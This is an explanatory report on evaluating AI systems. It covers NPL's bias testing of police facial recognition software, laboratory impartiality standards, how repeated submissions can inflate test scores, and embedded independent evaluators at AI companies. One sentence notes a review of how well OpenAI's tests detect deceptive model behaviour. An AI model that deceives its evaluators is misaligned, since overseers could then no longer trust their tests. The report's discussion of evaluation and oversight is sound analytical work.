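
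The last column of the table, which is not NPL's, applies a guard band of 1.645 standard errors on both sides of the limit. This keeps the risk of wrongly passing or failing a system exactly at the limit to about 5%.

| Watchlist | Threshold | Rate for Black women (standard error) | NPL's comparison with 0.1% | With a guard band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18,000 | 50 | 0.267% (0.173) | Above | Undecided |
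| 18,000 | 45 | 0.502% (0.202) | Above | Fails |
| 18,000 | 40 | 1.024% (0.228) | Above | Fails |
| 1,800 | 50 | 0.027% (0.018) | Below | Passes |
| 1,800 | 45 | 0.051% (0.021) | Below | Passes |
| 1,800 | 40 | 0.103% (0.023) | Above | Undecided |

NPL ignored the uncertainty when it compared the rates with the limit. In the last row, it found the software not equitable because 0.103% is more than 0.1%, although the standard error is seven times as large as that difference. The same rule would have passed a rate of 0.097% with just as little reason, so it does not always favour protecting the public, even though both of the doubtful cases here went against the software.

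### What NPL means by "equitable"

In the Cognitec report, NPL lists three conditions under which it considers a system equitable:

- there is no variation in performance between groups, for example because there are no false positives
- the variation is not statistically significant
- the variation is inconsequential for the people affected

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which covers a rival product, joins the same conditions with "or", so meeting any one is enough.

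This makes the standard easier to meet in a small test, because a test with fewer people is more likely to produce no false positives, and any difference it does find is less likely to be significant. NPL used 401 volunteers to guard against this, but even that number isn't always enough. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White people, and NPL considered the variation too small to assess as statistically significant.

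The same thing happened with Corsight at a threshold of 55. With a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated false positive rate for Black women is 0.083%, with a standard error of 0.083 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be twice the College of Policing's limit. NPL considers the software equitable at this setting because three people with false alerts are too few to show a significant difference, but the test does not establish whether it is equitable.

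An equivalence test would reverse the burden of proof. The laboratory would first set the largest difference between groups it would tolerate, such as half a percentage point. It would call the system equitable only if the whole plausible range of the difference lay within that limit. A small test would then usually be inconclusive, giving police forces a reason to pay for a larger one.

A metrology laboratory has no special authority to decide whether a difference is inconsequential, because that is a judgement about people's lives. In the Idemia report, NPL reasons that a missed match generally has little effect on the person in the picture. But it may well matter to a victim whose attacker is missed. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's software missed 17% of the true matches for Black men and 1% of those for Asian men.

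NPL did not give a verdict on Cognitec. In the Corsight report, it tightened its definition of equitable so that any statistically significant difference between groups must also be inconsequential, and it used the College of Policing's limit to help judge this. It then found the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and above, but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. The police website's summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50 among the thresholds NPL considered but gives the findings on group differences only for 55 and 63, which leaves out the unfavourable result.

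### What the Cognitec test left out

NPL assessed only the software's output and states that correction of bias by human operators was beyond the scope of the evaluation. The differences between groups would do little harm if operators rejected every false candidate, but if they accepted most of them, the harm would be close to that expected from the software's error rates. False candidates are hard to reject because the software selects the people who look most like the suspect.

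The photographs were also better than many that police use. They were sharp, and the volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart. Police images often come from security cameras, including some of the 3,813 that Police Scotland searched for in the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. NPL warns that scores can change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold. Its standard errors don't cover this, because they only estimate how much scores would vary with other volunteers under the same conditions. The Corsight test gives an idea of how much conditions can matter, as the share of true matches found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. That is slightly more than the variation between demographic groups.

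The real database is also about a hundred times as large as NPL's. In the Corsight report, NPL assumes that a small false positive rate grows in proportion to the number of photographs, because each one is another chance of a mistake. At the same threshold, false positives would probably be far more common with the real database than in the test, although a rate of 2.7% can't grow a hundredfold.

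The gaps between groups would also change, because the test's ratios hold for a balanced database and the police database isn't balanced. If it reflects the arrest figures NPL used, about 190,000 of its photographs show Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 2.5 million show White women, more than 80 times as many. White women would therefore gain far more lookalikes, and the hundredfold gap between the two groups could shrink to less than tenfold. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has published the database's actual make-up alongside the test.

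### Who chose the threshold

NPL measured the error rates at a range of thresholds, and the police chose which one to use. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, describes how they chose it. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an NPL review that the software was more likely to return false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, had them raise the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

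The forces had a real concern, but this drop doesn't show how many useful leads they lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed only about 7% of the true matches, whereas the police lost three quarters of their potential matches. Many of those may have been false candidates, which the higher threshold was meant to remove. The police may also have lost many more true matches than expected from the test, if blurred pictures from real cases score lower than NPL's sharp ones. The council could have told these explanations apart by checking how many of the lost candidates had turned out to be the right person.

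The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office wrote in its summary that, at the police's setting, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reach 99%, and those thresholds also produce substantial false positive rates and large gaps between groups. The Home Office described this less plainly in its summary, writing that the software is more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

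The Home Office published NPL's report on 4 December 2025. The next day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, complained that nobody had told it about the bias despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the elected commissioners who oversee police forces made a similar complaint. They said that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework" and that people had known about the failures without telling the communities affected.

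It is hard to blame the laboratory for this silence, because it had measured the problem and reported it to its client, which held the results for more than a year. But the episode shows a limit of commissioned testing, which protects the public only if someone outside the client's organisation sees the results.

Cognitec objected that the police were using old software. A company spokesperson told Biometric Update that several upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). NPL's findings don't apply to version 5.9, which was current at the time, but the company's statement doesn't replace a test of that version on the same photographs.

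### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office had already bought a replacement from Idemia, and NPL tested it with the same volunteers and filler images. In all 3,513 searches with a true match, the right person ranked first and scored at least 3,981. In the searches without a true match, the highest score was 3,051. Any threshold between these scores therefore gave perfect results for every group.

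NPL tested both products on the same photographs, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either result alone. With no false positives, Idemia's software found every true match, while Cognitec's found 91.9%. When NPL lowered Idemia's threshold far enough to produce false positives, the rates also differed less between demographic groups than Cognitec's did. At an overall false positive rate of 2%, Idemia's rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.9% for White men, compared with 9.9% and 0.0% for Cognitec at an overall rate of 2.7%.

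The perfect score excludes comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores were in the range typical of true matches. NPL also used the same photographs to find the best range of thresholds and to report the perfect score, so the result will probably be slightly worse on new ones. The highest score for a false match will rise in a database with millions more faces. The police have plenty of room to raise the threshold to compensate, because at 6,040 the software still found 99% of true matches. At much higher thresholds, differences between groups would appear. At 7,727, the software found 98.3% of true matches for Asian men and 90.2% for Black women.

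The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test accurately stated that some settings show no significant variation between groups, and left later changes to the settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy". In November 2026, however, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the new software as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which no test with 60 Black women could prove. The same announcement promised that forces could start using the software from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs had learned about the bias in the old software.

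NPL's first test with these volunteers, on NEC's software, had more reassuring results. NPL's *Equitability study* (2023) covered three police uses. The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reports no variation between groups in searches made after an event. For live use, NPL found settings with no significant differences between groups. The contrast between NEC and Cognitec on this set of photographs suggests that such bias depends on the product and is not unavoidable in face recognition.

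### The inspectorate's report and the announced law

The Home Office defended the old software mainly by saying that trained people check every match. By November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the system.

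The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some acted without enough further checks, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

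These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, but nobody has measured how often operators reject a false candidate, or whether they do so equally well for all groups. The error rate of the software and its operators together is therefore unknown. NPL could measure it by giving operators real lists of candidates from searches where it knows the right answer.

The data regulator, the ICO, had meanwhile begun auditing police forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentions that Essex Police had paused its live face recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

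On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced a law on police use of face recognition. It plans to create an independent watchdog. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop it from using the technology. Police will have to use technologies that have been independently tested for bias by age, sex and race, and a legal code of practice will set standards for all forces.

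The announcement gives no maximum error rate. If the code sets one, it will also have to specify the size of the database and the threshold at which the limit applies. At a threshold of 45, NPL's estimate of the error rate for Black women with Corsight's software meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 when the watchlist has 1,800 people, but is five times over it when the watchlist has 18,000.

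## Staying impartial while helping developers understand failures

When a laboratory finds a fault, the developer wants to know how to repair it. The laboratory may have a good idea, but if it helps with the repair and then retests the system, it would be judging its own work. LNE therefore explains failures without recommending repairs. Jourdain told DirectIndustry that LNE's role is "to analyze and diagnose, not to prescribe solutions".

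### The rules for laboratories and certifiers

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Under clause 4.1 of the 2017 edition, a laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its own activities and its staff's relationships, and be able to show how it removes or reduces them. A laboratory can have conflicts of interest and still meet this duty if it manages them. Even a manufacturer's in-house laboratory can be accredited under the standard, so accreditation alone doesn't make a laboratory a third party.

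Under clause 7.8.7, only authorised staff may give opinions and interpretations, the laboratory must record what they are based on, and the report must label them clearly. "The software misidentified 36% of the plants in low sun" is a result, while "glare from wet soil probably caused this" is an opinion. If the laboratory gives an opinion in conversation with the client, it must keep a record of the conversation.

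The 2005 edition of the standard listed guidance on improvements as one kind of opinion. The current edition drops the list but doesn't forbid such guidance, so a laboratory can suggest a repair and keep its accreditation. Jourdain's line is therefore stricter than the standard requires.

ISO/IEC 17065 (2012 edition) covers the certification of products, processes and services. Under clause 4.2.6, a certifier may not offer or provide consultancy to its clients. Consultancy here means taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing a product to be certified, or in the equivalent work on a process or service. The ban covers the certifier's whole legal entity, so another department can't give the advice instead. The certifier may still explain its findings and clarify the requirements. The people who evaluated the product may not decide whether to certify it.

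LNE certifies AI development processes as well as testing systems, which probably helps explain why it keeps to the stricter line in its tests.

### From an overall score to a proposed repair

A laboratory can tell a developer a lot or a little about a failure. The weeding robot, for example, had an error rate of 4% in three kinds of light and 36% in low sun. If the laboratory tested it on 1,000 plants, 250 in each kind of light, the software would have misidentified 90 plants in low sun and 30 in the other three conditions together, for an overall error rate of 12%.

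If the laboratory reports only the 12%, the developer can compare its robot with others but doesn't know what to improve. Reporting a single score like this carries very little risk for the laboratory, although the risk grows if the developer keeps returning for more tests.

A score for each kind of light shows the developer that three quarters of the errors happen in low sun, so they can collect more pictures early in the morning. LNE recommends defining metrics well because they help trace the cause of poor performance. For example, if the robot missed most of the 90 plants altogether and seldom mistook a weed for a bean, it probably has trouble finding plants in the glare.

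These scores also show the developer which conditions the laboratory tests. The developer could then work on those conditions and neglect others that farmers meet just as often. Scores for very small groups reveal even more. If a separate score for ryegrass on straw in low sun is based on two plants, the developer can work out how the software did on almost every individual item.

The photographs the software got wrong may be the most helpful feedback for an engineer, who might see at once that reflections from wet soil hide the edges of the seedlings. But once the developer has them, they are no longer secret, and failed items are the worst ones to give away. Memorising 30 plants chosen at random would correct about four errors and lower the software's error rate by less than half a point, whereas memorising 30 failures would lower it from 12% to 9%, even though the robot would be no better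 in the field.

The laboratory therefore has to retire any photographs it hands over and replace them with equally difficult ones, because otherwise the test gets easier for this robot each time. It takes less work to show the developer similar photographs that were never part of the test, and these would usually reveal the glare just as well.

In a grey-box test, the laboratory can look for the faulty stage. Suppose the robot's software first outlines each plant and then names the species. If the developer discloses the outlines, the laboratory can compare them with outlines drawn by its annotators. It might find that the software drew no usable outline for 80 of the 90 plants. The developer then knows to work on the outlining step rather than collect pictures of ryegrass for the naming step.

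This can help the developer more than the failed photographs would, and the laboratory doesn't have to reveal any test items. But the laboratory has to trust the developer's account of how the software works. The diagnosis may also be incomplete. The step that names the species could be just as bad in low sun, but the test can't show this when that step has no outlines to work on. The laboratory could check by running the step on the annotators' outlines.

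Finally, the laboratory could propose a repair, such as a polarising filter on the camera or more training on pictures of wet soil. Good advice would save the developer time. But the laboratory knows less than the developer about the robot's budget and computing power. If the robot then fails a second test, the laboratory has to report that its own advice didn't work, and will be tempted to blame how the developer carried it out. If the robot passes, competitors who got no advice can fairly complain, especially in a contest such as ROSE.

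The line between diagnosis and prescription isn't sharp. An engineer who learns that the outlining step fails on wet soil in low sun has few repairs to choose from. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) suggests a more practical way to draw the line. The evaluator describes the problem and the evidence that would show it has been solved. The company decides how to repair it, and the evaluator tests again, including for new faults caused by the repair. For the robot, the laboratory might ask for an error rate below 8% on new photographs taken in low sun, with no increase in errors in other light. The laboratory would then be committed to a criterion it set in advance, but not to any particular repair.

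Some researchers want evaluators to help developers improve their systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present an assessment that deliberately includes concrete recommendations for improvement. They tried it on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They see assurance as constructive work with the people who build and use a system, and audits as more punitive.

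This makes sense when the main reader is the organisation that owns the system. It works less well when an outsider relies on the verdict, because an assessor who recommended a change has a reason to find that it worked. Kim and colleagues also count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which could include an assessor who works for the same company. Their evidence is therefore of little use for judging what a laboratory can safely do when outsiders depend on its independence.

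### How repeated testing wears out a test

Even the overall score gives something away if a developer can submit version after version. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of its software, all of which misidentify 12% of plants in the field. On 1,000 test plants, the measured rate varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) = 0.0103

or about one percentage point. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will on average score 10.1%. The developer can then advertise an improvement of almost two points that would vanish on new photographs. Versions of the same software usually share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller, but the best score would still flatter the product.

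A developer that combines the scores can do much better. Suppose a test involves classifying 1,000 photographs as weed or crop, and a developer submits 100 programs that calculate their answers from the pixels by arbitrary rules. Each program scores slightly above or below 50%. The developer reverses the answers of the programs that scored below 50% and submits one more program, which takes a majority vote of all 100. This program will score about 60% on the test, although it cannot tell weeds from crops and would still score about 50% on any other photographs. The developer can do this without seeing any of the test photographs.

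Few developers would cheat like this, but an honest team does something similar by accident if it keeps only the changes that raise its test score. Some of the resulting improvement will appear only on that test.

NIST's limit of one face recognition submission every four months is a good defence. A company can submit three versions a year, and in the example with 20 equally good versions, the best of three would gain only about 0.9 points. Submitting all 20 would take more than six years. A laboratory can also round its scores, or announce a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than the measurement uncertainty. The safest defence is to keep a separate set of photographs for the final test and use it once.

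A laboratory that charges for tests has less incentive to limit them, because it earns money from each one. LNE encourages companies to start testing as early as possible in development, and Jourdain said that small companies can get discounted tests for up to three years. Early testing makes sense because faults are cheaper to fix before a product is finished. But a start-up that tested on the same data every month for three years would make 36 submissions, so LNE would need different data for the final evaluation.

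### What LNE sells besides tests

LNE describes itself as the only organisation in France that offers both testing and certification of AI. It also sells several kinds of help, some much closer to advice than Jourdain's description of its tests suggests.

| LNE service | How close it comes to advice |
| --- | --- |
| Testing a finished system | Not advice, if LNE keeps to results and clearly labelled opinions |
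| Interpreting regulations and standards | Acceptable as clarification, closer to advice when LNE answers questions about a client's own product |
| Training | Harmless if general, but LNE also offers courses tailored to a client's practical questions |
| Help with an evaluation plan and its metrics | Shapes how the client tests its system, which is part of the process that LNE certifies |
| Support in developing and integrating generative AI | Probably counts as taking part in design |

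The case that this is a conflict of interest is fairly strong. If LNE helps a company write its evaluation plan and later certifies the company's development process, it examines its own work. The commercial risk is broader, because a company that gets a bad test result may buy its training and certification elsewhere, and the LNE staff who deal with it know this. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should not sell any repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. They compare this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

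The main defence is that the ban on consultancy applies client by client, so LNE can help one company with its evaluation plan and certify another. ISO 42001 certificates, which cover a company's management of AI, come under another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, with a similar ban. That standard allows certifiers to teach general courses but not to provide solutions for a particular client. ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a mechanism for overseeing impartiality, such as a committee in which no single interest dominates. Accreditation bodies such as Cofrac can inspect the files of the laboratories and certifiers they accredit, and can suspend their accreditation.

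There is also a practical argument for keeping these jobs together. Few people understand both measurement and AI, and those who help companies plan their tests learn where systems tend to fail. But a small staff makes separation harder. In 2021, LNE had only about fifteen AI specialists, so it must have been hard to keep anyone who had advised a company from later helping to evaluate it.

LNE's list of services does not show that it has broken any rule. But LNE calls itself independent on its AI web pages without explaining how it separates advice from certification, or whether the same client can buy both. It could resolve most of the doubt by publishing one rule, for example that it will not certify a process it has advised on in the past two years. Until then, anyone relying on an LNE certificate should ask the certified company what else it bought from LNE.

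### Who pays and who sees the results

Impartiality is harder to protect when the seller of an AI system pays for its evaluation than when a buyer does. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

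A laboratory with secret test data and a fixed plan has much less freedom than a rating agency, because it can't easily turn an error rate of 12% into one of 8%. But it usually agrees on the scope with the client before the test, and commercial pressure can do the most harm at that stage. If the plan leaves out tests in low sun, the laboratory can honestly report that the robot in the example has an error rate of 4%.

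The EU subsidy makes independent tests cheaper for small companies. Jourdain put the discount at around 20 to 40%, so a test with a list price of €50,000 would cost them about €30,000 to €40,000. More companies can then afford one, but the client still chooses the laboratory and has a say in the scope, and LNE still loses the whole job if the client goes elsewhere.

State ownership prevents AI companies from buying LNE or NPL, but both laboratories still need income from clients. NIST gets most of its money from Congress, so it can publish a bad result without worrying about losing the developer's business.

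The results of an impartial test may never be published. Clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to keep client information confidential unless the client makes it public, the two have agreed otherwise or the law requires disclosure. Companies can therefore advertise good results and keep bad ones private. Suppose ten companies have their weeding robots tested privately, and only the best three publish their scores. A buyer who sees those three may overestimate how well weeding robots work in general, even though all three reports are accurate.

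NIST avoids this in its face recognition tests by publishing results under the developer's name, which developers know before they submit anything. Publication may deter companies with unfinished products, though they have the most to learn from a test. Private reports are better for finding faults during development, but once a product is on sale, a public report better supports claims about it.

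Kalkar and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company and an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. LNE could adopt something like this for any test that a client mentions in its advertising. The client's trade secrets would stay private, but readers would learn that the robot had never been tested in low sun.

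### Independent evaluators outside the state

Private organisations such as METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research do much of the testing of the most capable AI models. They face the same questions about money and publication, often more acutely, because the models stay on the developer's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says these evaluators depend on company goodwill and argues that their access and finances should be secure whatever they find.

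The AI Evaluator Forum, which brings together independent evaluators, has a standard for their work called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions for a credible evaluation. The evaluator must be able to send the model any questions it likes, and ideally also have access to the model's internals. It needs enough time, and enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results. It must control the scope, the methods and how it presents the results, and be open about how it worked.

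ISO/IEC 17025 mainly sets duties for the laboratory, whereas AEF-1 also sets them for the company being tested. This difference matters a great deal when a company can give the evaluator three days with a model and then switch off access, but little when the client delivers a robot to the laboratory. AEF-1 is also stricter about scope. A commercial LNE test in which the client helps decide what to measure probably wouldn't meet AEF-1's condition on control, even if LNE followed ISO/IEC 17025 perfectly.

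Adan and colleagues think AEF-1 leaves out the earlier question of whether an evaluator can get adequate access on its own terms and keep it. Their example is a 2025 joint test of AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and annotated data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running the models itself. Such an evaluator may have good ideas about what to test but be unable to check the results.

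In September 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and embed independent evaluators within their companies, with access similar to an employee's. The main argument for this, made in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that an evaluator who sees only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research hoped to do this work itself, so it had an interest in making the case.

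On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

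More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter published the same day, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no pay that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture does not seem to meet the last condition. Such a large firm can afford to lose Anthropic's money more easily than a small evaluator could, but it also has a business that relies on Anthropic's products, so a harsh report could damage both companies.

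Anthropic's second arrangement looks more independent. In October it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the criterion that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

The first results came out on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but to avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than silent editing, but outsiders still can't check much of the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement. NIST also keeps material secret in its face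 recognition tests, but it publishes its procedure and formulas, so readers know how it calculated each error rate.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The evaluators receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

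The terms for Apollo Research are the clearest example of how such an agreement can protect a critical finding. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Under these terms, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

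A company could still use confidentiality as an excuse to remove an embarrassing detail, but it would know that the evaluator can tell readers how much the removal weakens the report. NPL had no comparable arrangement to make the Cognitec results public while the police were deciding on the threshold.

The evaluators in two of the other agreements treat the boundary between diagnosis and repair differently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, with findings for both the company and the public. This is diagnosis in Jourdain's sense. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire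 would be a poor choice to judge those improvements afterwards.

Under all of these agreements, the company can still choose its evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose to change that with a pooled fund. The law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance, and a separate administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto these tests and investigations. The proposal is partly modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies and gets its money from compulsory fees.

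Such a fund would directly address the problem of companies shopping around for a lenient evaluator. It would also make its administrator very powerful, since an evaluator that lost the administrator's favour might have no other source of work. Some of the people who proposed the fund work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could benefit from it, though this is no reason to reject the idea. A bigger obstacle is that the fund needs legislation. California passed a law in September 2026 to recognise qualified independent evaluators, but it doesn't require any AI company to use one. Illinois will require the largest developers to have annual audits by financially independent auditors from 2028.

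National metrology laboratories could instead check whether evaluation methods measure what they are supposed to measure, a role for which Kalkar and colleagues name NIST as an example. A laboratory that did only this would not have AI companies as clients or decide whether their products pass. It could publish everything except the secret test items, and its advice on how to improve a test would not compromise a later verdict on anyone's product.

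## What a test report, a certificate and a legal approval each establish

AI products often come with official documents that customers can easily confuse. For example, the maker of a program that marks possible tumours on lung CT scans might have a test report from a metrology laboratory, a certificate for its development process, and the right to put the CE mark on the program and sell it in the European Union.

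For the test report, the laboratory ran version 4.1 of the program on 2,000 scans from three French hospitals, one scan per patient. Radiologists had already agreed on the correct answer for each. The program flagged 184 of the 200 scans that showed a tumour, or 92%, and 270 of the 1,800 that showed none, or 15%. The laboratory gives a likely range of 88% to 96% for the first rate and 13% to 17% for the second. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, by Adel, Bilson and colleagues at NPL (2024), would count a report without these ranges as incomplete.

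The report establishes how often version 4.1 was wrong on the tested scans and roughly how often it would be wrong on similar ones. It doesn't establish that 92% is good enough unless someone set a requirement and a decision rule beforehand.

For the process certificate, auditors examined how the company develops AI, including whether it keeps its training scans separate from its test scans. They did not measure how many tumours the program finds.

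The CE mark is the legal document of the three. The French medicines agency ANSM describes it as proof that a medical device meets the EU's requirements for safety and performance. No ministry approves each device. EU law sorts devices into four risk classes. According to a Council of the EU document, the class determines whether the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated to assess products. For the lung program, a notified body examined the manufacturer's evidence and issued a certificate, and the manufacturer then applied the mark.

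| Document | What the issuer examined | What it establishes | What would prove it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test report | The outputs of version 4.1 on 2,000 scans | The error rates on those scans, with their uncertainty | Wrong reference answers or a miscount |
| Process certificate | The company's methods and records | The company followed the certifier's rules for developing AI | Evidence that it broke those rules, for example by training on test scans |
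| Notified body's certificate | The manufacturer's quality management and technical documents | In the assessor's judgement, the device meets the legal requirements for its intended purpose | A legal requirement that the device did not meet |

A careful company with too few training scans could earn the process certificate and still get a poor test report, while a careless one could do well in the test by luck. If a fourth hospital with different scanners finds that the program detects only 80% of tumours, neither the test report nor the process certificate is wrong. The legal approval is more open to challenge, because the manufacturer may have declared the program suitable for those scanners.

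The documents can also support each other. Median Technologies had LNE evaluate Eyonis, its AI product for lung scans. In a customer testimonial published by LNE, *Temoignage Median Technologies Eyonis*, the company says the evaluation makes its results more credible and lets it approach a future certification with more confidence. LNE publishes testimonials to attract customers, but the company's reasoning is sound, since an assessor should give more weight to an outside test than to the manufacturer's own.

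### LNE's certificate for AI development

LNE began work on its process certificate in October 2020 with companies including Orange, Thales, Schneider Electric and Capgemini. It put a trial version of the requirements online for public comment until 21 May 2021, ActuIA reported, and launched the certification that July.

Auditors follow an application from design through development and evaluation to launch. They check the company's processes, not its results, according to ActuIA's report on the first certificate. That certificate went to Axionable, a 50-person firm in Paris and Montreal that provides AI services for sustainability. Axionable had also belonged to the group that drew up the requirements. Companies often help write the standards they later follow, and LNE also consulted the public, but Axionable's certification is little indication of how hard the audit would be for a company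 outside that group.

LNE has sometimes made the certificate sound broader than it is. Its director general, Thomas Grenon, said at the time that certification helps an emerging technology become a safe one, and LNE still tells developers that they can use the certificate to show they meet their clients' performance and ethical requirements. Stéphane Jourdain of LNE was more careful in 2024. He told DirectIndustry that the certificate "doesn't imply that the AI is effective, safe, or ethical" and called it a starting point that is far from sufficient.

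Jourdain's account fits what the auditors do. They can confirm that a company has a procedure for deciding how many missed tumours to tolerate and that it followed the procedure, but the company could still have made a bad decision.

The certificate has an advantage over a test report when the product is updated. The laboratory's figures apply only to version 4.1, but if the company keeps to its certified process, it will develop version 4.2 under the same rules. An audit can also uncover problems that a black-box test can't, such as missing records of where the training scans came from. LNE both tests and certifies, so it is well placed to find out whether certified companies make more accurate products.

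ISO/IEC 42001 is broader than LNE's certificate and further removed from the product. It covers how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks and how managers review them. LNE says its own certificate complements the standard by dealing specifically with development, and that the two together offer a framework in line with the EU's AI Act. A company with both will probably find it easier to comply with the Act, but neither certificate gives it any special legal status. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, which gives customers more reason to trust the audit but no information about the product.

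### Why LNE could not certify performance

A certificate of performance would be more useful to a hospital. Jourdain said in 2024 that everyone wanted such certificates, but that AI had no equivalent of the standards that define how to test physical products. The AI Act set out expectations without prescribing methods. Certified tests would also need access to data, which is a legal problem in health care.

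With a standard hardness test, two competent laboratories should get nearly the same number for the same steel. For the lung program, a standard would have to specify which patients to include, how many radiologists must agree, and whether a mark one centimetre from a tumour counts as finding it. Without such rules, one laboratory could honestly report 92% and another 84% for the same version. If a certificate required 90%, whether the program qualified would then depend on which laboratory tested it.

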